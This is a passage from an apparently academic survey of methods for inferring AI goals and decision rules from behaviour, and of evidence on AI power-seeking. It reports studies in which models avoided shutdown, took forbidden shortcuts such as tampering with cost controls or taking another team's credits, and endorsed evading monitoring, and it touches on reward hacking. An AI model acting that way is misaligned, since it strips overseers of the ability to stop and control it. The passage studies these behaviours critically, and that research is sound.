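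A more serious problem is that the formula makes how often an agent picks an option depend only on value. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) illustrate this with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When both are easy to find, it heads for the orange star. When the route to the orange star takes more search to find, it heads for the blue one. A Boltzmann model can't explain the change, because the rewards and the lengths of the best routes are the same in both cases.

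### Goal inference for planners with limited search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, include the agent's search for a plan in their model. The agent draws a random limit on how many states it can examine, then looks for a route to its goal with a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. If it reaches the limit first, it heads for a promising state it has found and plans again from there. The limit averages 38 states with their usual settings.

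The observer starts with a list of possible goals and simulates many such agents pursuing them. As each real action arrives, the observer gives more weight to the simulated agents that match it. The observer can therefore infer a goal even from a failed attempt. In one example, an agent wastes its only key on the first of two doors that stand between it and a blue gem. It can no longer reach the gem, but the mistake makes sense only if the agent wanted that gem, and the method infers that it did.

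Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Boltzmann-based inference on four tasks. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's actions. The last column is for a version that had advance access to the states the agent would visit and could concentrate its computation on them.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
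|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did no better than chance on the second and fourth tasks, largely because its calculations hadn't converged. With advance knowledge, it beat the limited-search method on all four tasks, although it was behind on three of them halfway through the actions. These accuracies are therefore better evidence that the limited-search method saves computation than that it correctly describes how agents err.

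The evidence from people supports the account more directly. Eight volunteers watched ten agents and judged each agent's goal. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search method's results and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann method given advance knowledge. When five people performed two of the tasks, the limited-search method identified their goals 79 per cent of the time in the gem task and 73 per cent in the block task.

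These results depended on the researchers giving the observer the rules of the environment, a short list of goals that included the true one, and the kind of planner to look for. In most tests, a planner of that kind had also produced the suboptimal behaviour. The method tolerated some mismatch between the assumed planner and the agent's, but its accuracy with the blocks fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agent used a much cruder estimate of its distance from the goal.

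### Estimating how much an agent computes

Jacob and colleagues try to learn the budget as well as the goal. They assume that the agent uses an algorithm that can stop at any time and still give an answer, and they treat the stopping time $\beta$ as hidden. For an agent or group of agents $i$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{\beta}p_i(\beta)\,\pi(a\mid s;R,\beta).$$

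The method then finds the reward function $R$ and the distribution of budgets $p_i$ that make the observed actions most likely. Running the algorithm once to its longest stopping time also gives its answers at all earlier stopping times, so trying every budget takes little extra computation.

Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents that walked through a maze with five exits, looking 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these planning budgets almost perfectly and correctly predicted 44 per cent of new moves, against 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann temperatures did not differ significantly between agents with different budgets. Jacob and colleagues had generated the moves with the same model that they then fitted, but even under these ideal conditions the method got more than half the new moves wrong, probably because of errors in the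 inferred rewards.

The other two tests used people. In a game with 46,994 rounds, one player described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. The budget was the number of times a player reasoned about how the other would interpret a description. With players grouped by skill, the new model identified the right colour 84.0 per cent of the time and a Boltzmann model 83.9 per cent. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the new model scored 82.7 per cent and the Boltzmann model 83.5. The new model did add an interpretation of how players reasoned. The weakest appeared to describe colours literally, while the stronger ones sometimes allowed for what the listener might think.

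For chess, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million human moves to suggest likely moves and estimate the value of positions. They then fitted search budgets to about 75,000 moves. Their model correctly predicted 44.17 per cent of moves when they grouped players by rating. A model that assumed the same amount of search for everyone predicted 43.64 per cent, and one that imitated human moves without searching predicted 42.06 per cent. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games that allowed more time.

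This is good evidence that behaviour contains information about how much someone has thought. It is weaker evidence that a goal and a budget can be learned together, because the researchers assumed that chess players want to win and chose the search algorithm in advance. Their method would still assign a search budget to a player who recognises good positions without searching, and that number might be useful for prediction even though the player does no search.

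### What a wrong model of rationality does to the inferred goal

All of these models are wrong in some respect, so it matters which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study this question for an observer with unlimited data. The observer assumes a different decision rule from the one the agent uses, and finds a reward function that explains the agent's behaviour under the assumed rule. Skalse and Abate count the error as harmless if the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one.

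By this standard, an observer who assumes perfect optimality can't afford any error. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can afford quite a lot. If the agent gives every action some probability, the inference succeeds exactly when its most likely actions in each state are the best ones:

$$\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid s)=\arg\max_a Q^{*}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. If the observer also wants to know how the agent ranks policies that aren't optimal, the only harmless error is a wrong temperature.

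Systematic errors can therefore mislead the observer about an agent's preferences far more than random errors, which have little effect. The agent that prefers the orange star but usually settles for the blue one violates the condition that an agent's most likely action is its best, so the observer will conclude that it prefers blue. Agents with limited knowledge or search often err in this way, so the standard model is least reliable for the agents that the optimality assumption fails to describe.

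Skalse and Abate also show that assuming the wrong discount rate can make the inference wrong. In the first Pac-Man example, the cherry gave more reward per step, but at $\gamma=0.5$ Pac-Man went left into the ghost because the cherry took one step longer to reach. An observer who believes that he cares only about his long-run average reward will infer that death gives him at least as much reward as the cherry. If someone then places the ghost and the cherry each one move away, the observer will expect him to die, but he will take the cherry.

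The same result applies to the rules that determine how one state leads to another. If those rules or the discount rate change, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies, even if the observer assumed the right decision rule. However, Skalse and Abate require the optimal policies to match exactly, and they expect a slightly wrong discount rate to cause only slight errors.

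### Inferring the decision rules of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) proposes IRL as one way to examine what models learn from human feedback, since the reward function used in that training is hard to interpret. *IR³* (2026) uses a version of this to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended. It compares a model before and after such training, and assumes the two are related by Ortega and Braun's formula for an agent that is penalised for the information it uses, with the earlier model as the base distribution. For a given prompt, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the reward for that response. To estimate $R$, a second network learns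 to pick out the trained model's response from a set in which the earlier model wrote all the others.

In most settings nobody knows the base distribution, but here developers have a copy of it. Suppose a model agreed to stop work in 50 per cent of cases before training and 90 per cent afterwards. The inferred reward for agreeing is then higher than the inferred reward for refusing by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

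That number doesn't have to represent a goal of the model. As long as the earlier model gave every response some probability, some reward function will fit the trained model exactly, whatever the training did. A good fit therefore isn't evidence that the model pursues the reward. The reward function may only measure which habits the training strengthened, as Turner would expect. *IR³* acknowledges the related problem that several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

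One could also look at how the agent reaches its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, while Bob bets as if his were even better. She might stay in because she wants money and the cards lead her to expect a win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and his confidence leads her to expect a loss. Her action is the same either way, but the program that produced it would show which information she used and what she wanted. This works only if the names of the program's parts describe them accurately.

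Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not reflect how they choose. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) tested whether the written search explains the choice. The traces contained sequences that looked several moves ahead, but a model of the choices that ignored those deeper positions explained the moves best. Estimating the language models' planning depth from their traces would have overstated it. In people, by contrast, expertise depends mainly on searching more deeply. The result for language models may not hold for other models or tasks, but it is a good reason to check a written plan against the choices that follow it.

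### From familiar choices to rare ones

For power-seeking, the important choices are ones that an observer seldom sees, such as whether to resist shutdown. A rule that predicts ordinary choices very well may be wrong about these. Suppose we know that Pac-Man values the cherry at 10, the apple at 0 and being switched off at 8. In 1,000 choices between the fruits, he has taken the cherry every time. Three decision rules would explain this, and they give different predictions when someone adds the off switch to his options:

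| Decision rule | Takes the cherry over the apple | Switches himself off |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 0% |
| Boltzmann, $T=1$ | 99.995% | 12% |
| Satisficer, $t=7$ | 100% | 50% |

Even the Boltzmann agent has about a 96 per cent chance of making 1,000 choices without taking an apple. With 100,000 choices between these fruits, we could identify the Boltzmann agent but still couldn't tell the maximiser from the satisficer. A few choices between the cherry and another fruit worth 8 would be much more informative. So a fitted rule deserves more trust if the familiar choices included some between options of similar value, and if the rare option resembles something the agent has already had to weigh.

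The example assumes that Pac-Man understands what the switch does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows what can happen when an observer doesn't know what an agent believes. The paper makes the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see the utility it receives, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. Only the agent's beliefs about other environments are unknown.

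In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Of all patients, 40 per cent have a certain blood-pressure reading, and the second treatment works for all of them while the first works for half. Doctors now want to use the system for patients whose reading is caused by another drug. The system won't necessarily prefer the second treatment for them, because most of them wouldn't have had that reading without the drug, and the training data contain nothing about how such patients would respond to either treatment once they had it. The system's behaviour is compatible with a belief that the second treatment would work 80 percentage points more often than the first in these patients, or 40 points less often.

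Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision. In a simple case, utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a situation arises in a fraction $f$ of training cases whichever option the agent takes. Let $a$ and $b$ be the success rates of two options in that situation. If someone now forces the situation to occur, the observer can rule out the second option only when

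$$a-b>\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

If the situation made up 90 per cent of training, a gap of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it made up half or less, no gap is enough, because $a-b$ can't exceed 1.

A command to shut down might be such a situation. Suppose operators sent it in 1 per cent of training runs, nearly always because the run was already failing, and the agent learned to stop because carrying on in those runs scored badly. It may believe that ignoring the command causes a bad score, or that those runs were going to fail anyway. Either belief would make it stop in training. If operators later interrupt a run that is going well, an agent with the first belief will stop, but one with the second may carry on.

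Weaker assumptions about the agent make prediction harder still. If the agent notices only differences in utility larger than $\lambda$, the observer needs $a-b>(1-f+\lambda)/f$. With $f=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the required gap doubles to 22 points. If the agent has learned some substitute for the utility that the observer measures, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the observer can no longer rule out any decision from the agent's behaviour. The same is true if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed but not how.

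These are worst-case limits, which allow for every set of beliefs that fits the data, however odd. Knowing what causes what in the environment, or watching the agent in several environments, can narrow the range. In the shutdown example, operators could send the command at random in some training runs, so that the agent learns what happens if it ignores the command when a run is going well. That choice would no longer be rare, so observers would have direct evidence about it. Doing the same for a real opportunity to take control of something important is much harder, because giving an agent that opportunity creates the risk the test is supposed to avoid.

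## Whether more capable AI systems choose more consistently, and choose power

An agent's past choices may not be enough to predict how it will decide when something unusual is at stake. Experimenters can learn more by giving the same AI system thousands of choices that they design themselves. They have used such experiments to examine two claims that people often confuse. The first is that AI systems choose more like optimisers as they become more capable, and the second is that they choose options that give them power, such as extra resources or freedom from shutdown. Neither claim implies the other, because a perfect optimiser will shut itself down if its goal ranks shutdown highest, and an erratic system may seize resources that are no use to it.

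### Consistent answers to hypothetical choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that larger language models answer hypothetical questions as if they had a stable ranking of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which state they would prefer from pairs of these descriptions, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to favour the option that came first.

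To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome $x$ varies between occasions, with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The model then picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $d = \mu(x) - \mu(y)$ and $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$. If $x$ is worth 1 more than $y$ on average and each has a variance of 1/2, the model picks $x$ 84 per cent of the time. As with Boltzmann rationality, larger differences in utility produce more reliable choices.

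This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. More capable models also assigned each gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

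One of Mazeika and colleagues' experiments tested something close to Bostrom's idea of an instrumental reason. It used 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, the first starting state might lead to the better final state 70 per cent of the time and the second only 20 per cent. An agent that valued the better final state at 1 and the other at 0, and valued the starting states only as means, would value the starting states at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones.

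The models behaved much less like maximisers when they could answer freely. For instance, a maximiser asked which painting it would save from a fire in a particular museum would always name the one it ranked highest. The largest models gave their top-ranked answer to questions of this kind a little over 60 per cent of the time.

The results on patience also suggest that larger models differ from the agent in the power-seeking theorems. That agent discounts exponentially, so a reward loses the same fraction of its weight with each step of delay. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models \$1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later, a hyperbolic curve fitted the larger models' choices better than an exponential one. Under a hyperbolic curve, a reward $n$ months away might have weight $1/(1+n)$. An agent with these weights prefers \$1,000 now to \$1,500 in a month, which is worth only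 \$750 to it now. But it prefers \$1,500 in 13 months to \$1,000 in 12, and after 12 months it will switch to the \$1,000. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference like this.

### Whether the stated preferences affect anything else

A model can answer A-or-B questions consistently even if its answers have little to do with its behaviour elsewhere. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models stated with the principles their choices followed in specific situations. Gemini's choices varied more in some areas, such as moral questions and the choice of a partner, while GPT's reasoning was more sensitive to context. The comparison left out Claude because its neutral answers showed no consistent principle.

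Zhou and Ackerman (2026) devised a more direct test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the preference experiment on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and confirmed that the models' answers were consistent. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

Next, they asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models, which could not see the promised outcome, judged which entry in each pair was better. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways, to check that the models could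 do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | First version judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the plea for effort improved the work in 25 of them. So the models had room to improve, and the judges could detect improvement.

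A defender of *Utility Engineering* could reply that the models may not have believed in the sponsor, or that a preference might affect which action a model takes without affecting how well it writes. The result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised outcome can matter, although training against helping with harm could also lower quality without any weighing of utilities. Still, Zhou and Ackerman have shown that a good fit to A-or-B answers isn't enough to identify the goal that a power-seeking theorem needs, because rearranging utilities that have no effect on a model's actions won't change those actions.

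### How much of its ability a model uses

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. Let $R_\pi$ be the score that a model with policy $\pi$ gets on a task, $\pi_0$ a policy that acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ the set of policies that need no more ability than the model has. They define goal-directedness as

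$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm. If the model averages 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that is bad at stacking blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as it is able.

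The experiments used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on each part of the task separately, such as measuring one block or comparing two arrangements. They then used those scores to simulate how well each model would do if it applied the same abilities to the whole task.

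Most models fell short of this standard, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all their ability. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

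The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. But it was only weakly related to ability. Two versions of GPT-4 carried out building plans almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the plan. This fits poorly with the steady rise in utility maximisation that Mazeika and colleagues observed. However, the two teams measured different things, and eight models are too few to establish how goal-directedness changes with capability. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, because those models kept making up the environment's replies.

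Their measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that takes one reading per block may be reasonably trading accuracy for speed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. A model with a low score isn't optimising for tall towers, but it might be optimising for something else.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's moves with the optimal ones in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with the whole grid always in view. The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, had no statistically significant effect on its performance. This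 is a small piece of evidence for the symmetry that Turner and Tadepalli's proof relies on, since the model's choices seemed to follow the goal when the goal moved.

Adding a key broke the symmetry. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistakes were moves towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. A rule that responded only to expected utility would treat the two paths alike. Perhaps the model has learned from human writing that keys in games are worth having.

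### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

When a model fails, it may fail in the same way every time or differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, treat this as the difference between an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal and one that pursues no goal consistently. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

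$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

A model's bias is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and its variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose error comes almost entirely from variance scores close to 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI risk, and fixing software bugs. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those tasks also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the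 shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

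Error-incoherence can rise as a model becomes more like an optimiser, so a higher score would not show that larger models are less like optimisers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the wrong one with probability $e$. In the squared-error version of the measure, one of three that Hägele and colleagues used, the squared bias is $2e^2$ and the variance is $2e(1-e)$. Error-incoherence is therefore $1-e$. A model that is wrong 40 per cent of the time scores 0.6, and one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time scores 0.99. A Boltzmann agent with the right goal would thus score higher as its temperature fell, even though it was approaching perfect maximisation.

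This arithmetic may explain part of the rise on hard questions, where larger models were more accurate. It can't explain the effect of longer reasoning, because accuracy was lower on the questions where models reasoned longer. The finding about length also matters more for power-seeking, since seizing or keeping power would usually take many steps.

Erratic behaviour over long tasks is also compatible with the consistent preferences in *Utility Engineering*, because each of those answers was a single letter. A model that makes the right move 99 per cent of the time will get through 100 moves without a mistake in only 37 per cent of attempts, assuming mistakes are independent. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it will get through 100 moves in 90 per cent of attempts, but 1,000 moves in only 37 per cent. If people give more capable models longer tasks, the models may become more reliable at each choice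 but remain just as erratic over a whole task.

Averaging can reduce some of this scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt. But a mistake need not ruin a task if the agent notices it and can recover.

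How inconsistency affects the power-seeking theorems depends on whether it occurs in an agent's choice of outcome or in the actions it takes to reach that outcome. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers agents that choose haphazardly among outcomes and then reach the one they chose. But inconsistency that builds up over a long series of actions could prevent an agent from reaching any outcome that takes sustained effort, including staying in operation despite opposition.

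### Computing POWER on a grid

*The Veto Variable* cites POWERplay, a set of software tools that Harris built at Gladstone AI in 2022, as a case where power-seeking incentives have become measurable. The tools calculate the POWER of every square in a small grid by drawing many random reward functions, finding the optimal policy for each and averaging the results.

Suppose an agent on a 3-by-3 grid can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, and each square's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent cares only about its next step, its POWER in a corner is the expected maximum of three rewards, which is 3/4. It is 4/5 in the middle of an edge and 5/6 in the centre. In larger mazes, a short-sighted agent has the most POWER at junctions, wherever they are, while a far-sighted agent has the most at the few squares from which it can reach the whole maze quickly.

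The colours on such a map can mislead, because they show each square's POWER relative to the others. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 on the 3-by-3 grid, POWER approaches 9/10 on every square, since a patient agent can walk to the best square from anywhere and stay there. The centre still has the highest POWER when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but only by a tiny margin. A position gives a lasting advantage only if an agent that leaves it, or is elsewhere, permanently loses access to some squares.

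Harris also simulated two agents, one standing for a human and the other for a more capable AI. Even when their final goals did not conflict, the agents on average valued positions in ways that put them in competition. This gives some support to Turner and colleagues' conjecture that far-sighted agents gain resources at one another's expense, though only on small grids. A reader questioned whether counting options measures power between agents at all. For example, a car buyer who publicly commits never to pay more than \$5,000 has given up options but may get a better price from a seller who would otherwise have held out for more.

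These experiments illustrate the theory but don't test whether AI systems behave as it predicts. In the single-agent experiments, an algorithm computed the best policy for every reward function, so the agents were guaranteed to be optimal.

### What models say about power and shutdown

In the preference experiments in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, then correlated the ratings with each model's utilities. The correlation was moderately positive for non-coercive power and didn't change with capability. The correlation for coercive power fell as models became more capable. Larger models mostly ranked outcomes involving coercive power low, although a few capable models were exceptions.

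Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences. This resembles the bias towards keeping present desires that Gallow derives for an agent with later choices to make. Mazeika and colleagues note that this result doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values. Given what Zhou and Ackerman found, it may not predict resistance either.

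InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring and copying oneself. A second language model judges whether each response proposes or endorses such behaviour. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) gave the scenarios to six versions of Qwen3, with either 4 or 30 billion parameters, and added one of two short instructions to each prompt. One told the model to put finishing its objective first and keep its ability to act, and the other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour.

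| Version of Qwen3 | Power-seeking responses, encouraged | Power-seeking responses, forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before instruction training | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B, trained to reason | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B, before instruction training | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B, trained to reason | 73.2% | 4.2% |

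Adding a couple of sentences to the prompt could make the same model endorse power-seeking in most scenarios or in hardly any. Hoscilowicz reports no results for prompts without an added instruction, so his figures don't show what the models would do by default.

Hoscilowicz also points out that the larger trained models had lower rates than the smaller ones when the instruction forbade power-seeking. But the printed percentages for the trained models correspond to 71 scored responses each, so 4.2 and 2.8 per cent differ by a single response, three against two. He warns against reading much into gaps of a few percentage points.

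### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

Experiments in which a model can actually interfere with its own shutdown have attracted more attention. Thorstad reviews them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the most comprehensive one he found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 leading models that continuing with a task would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

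Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had instructions to finish the task and no reason to think that shutdown served any purpose. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction brought its rate down to 2 per cent.

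Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then clarified the instructions further. Three leading models completely stopped avoiding shutdown once the prompt explained how they were supposed to allow it. The same happened when the prompt explained that the developers meant to wipe the model and replace it with a better one. That explanation should have given a model trying to survive a reason to resist.

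These replies make a strong case that unclear instructions caused most of the avoidance. Some concern remains, because an operator in a hurry may also give unclear instructions. The models that were best at the task were the ones that continued through the shutdown, as one would expect if greater capability makes a system more persistent when its instructions conflict. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because it comes from three such models and a single kind of task.

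### Shortcuts in realistic work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed their tests to avoid these ambiguities. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service from running out of budget, and can either request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, it has to save a training run that a cost-control system is about to end, and can either export the results or tamper with the controls. Some shortcuts involve gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, while others are ordinary rule-breaking, included for comparison.

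Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, which varied factors such as whether anyone was watching, how clear the rules were and how much was at stake. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The runs include two conditions in which the rules permitted the shortcut, so 5.1 per cent isn't the rate at which the models broke the rules.

The rate varied widely between models and tasks. Two Gemini models took the shortcut in 17 per cent of their runs, accounting for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models took it in about 2 per cent of theirs. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the cases.

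Blocking the official procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut would finish the task, had the largest effect. It raised the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version of the task, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. The increase from blocking the procedure is better evidence of instrumental choice than the overall rate, because the models took the shortcut more often when nothing else would finish the task. A simpler explanation is that some models try one tool after another until something works, reaching the forbidden one only when the permitted ones fail. In most runs, the models left the task unfinished rather than break the rule, which an agent that cared only about finishing would never do.

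The useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grid shows why such comparisons are necessary. The agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of the runs without a door. A key usually gives an agent more options, so someone who only counted pick-ups would have classed those runs as power-seeking. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise use their label only for the kind of action a model took, and don't infer why the model took it.

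### Why these rates do not test the theorems

A rate such as 5.1 per cent shows little about how variable any one choice is. Every model might take every shortcut about one time in twenty, or a few models might always take certain shortcuts while the rest never do. The shortcuts taken were concentrated in two models and three tasks, which rules out the first pattern, but three attempts per condition are too few to show much about a single case. A model with a 20 per cent chance of taking a shortcut would avoid it in all three attempts about half the time.

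Even precise rates would not test the power-seeking theorems, because an agent's behaviour under one goal can't show whether it is retargetable. Suppose testers find that a system resists shutdown in 5 per cent of runs. It might accept shutdown out of habit, with occasional lapses. Or it might choose Boltzmann-rationally, with a temperature of 1.67, among shutdown (utility 10) and two ways of staying on (utilities 5 and 0). The table shows how often each system would resist if someone rearranged its utilities.

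| System | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 5 | Shutdown worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a habit | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chooses Boltzmann-rationally | 5% | 95.2% | 99.8% |

Only the second system has the tendency the theorems describe. A high rate of resistance would be just as ambiguous, since a system might resist out of habit.

The experiments that change the prompt don't supply the missing comparison either. Hoscilowicz adds instructions that tell the model directly whether to seek power, while the theorems rearrange the values of outcomes without reference to power. Blocking the official procedure changes the available options but not the goal. Zhou and Ackerman come closest to a rearrangement by swapping the outcomes that a winning entry would fund, but they measured only the quality of the writing, and none of their outcomes involved shutting down the model.

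The preference experiments do bear on a different step, the inference from what most possible goals favour to what real systems will do. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. If those utilities reflect the models' goals at all, the goals of real systems cluster in a small part of the range of possible goals, which the theorems count equally. Nearly all real systems might then resist shutdown, or nearly all might accept it, regardless of which choice most possible goals favour.
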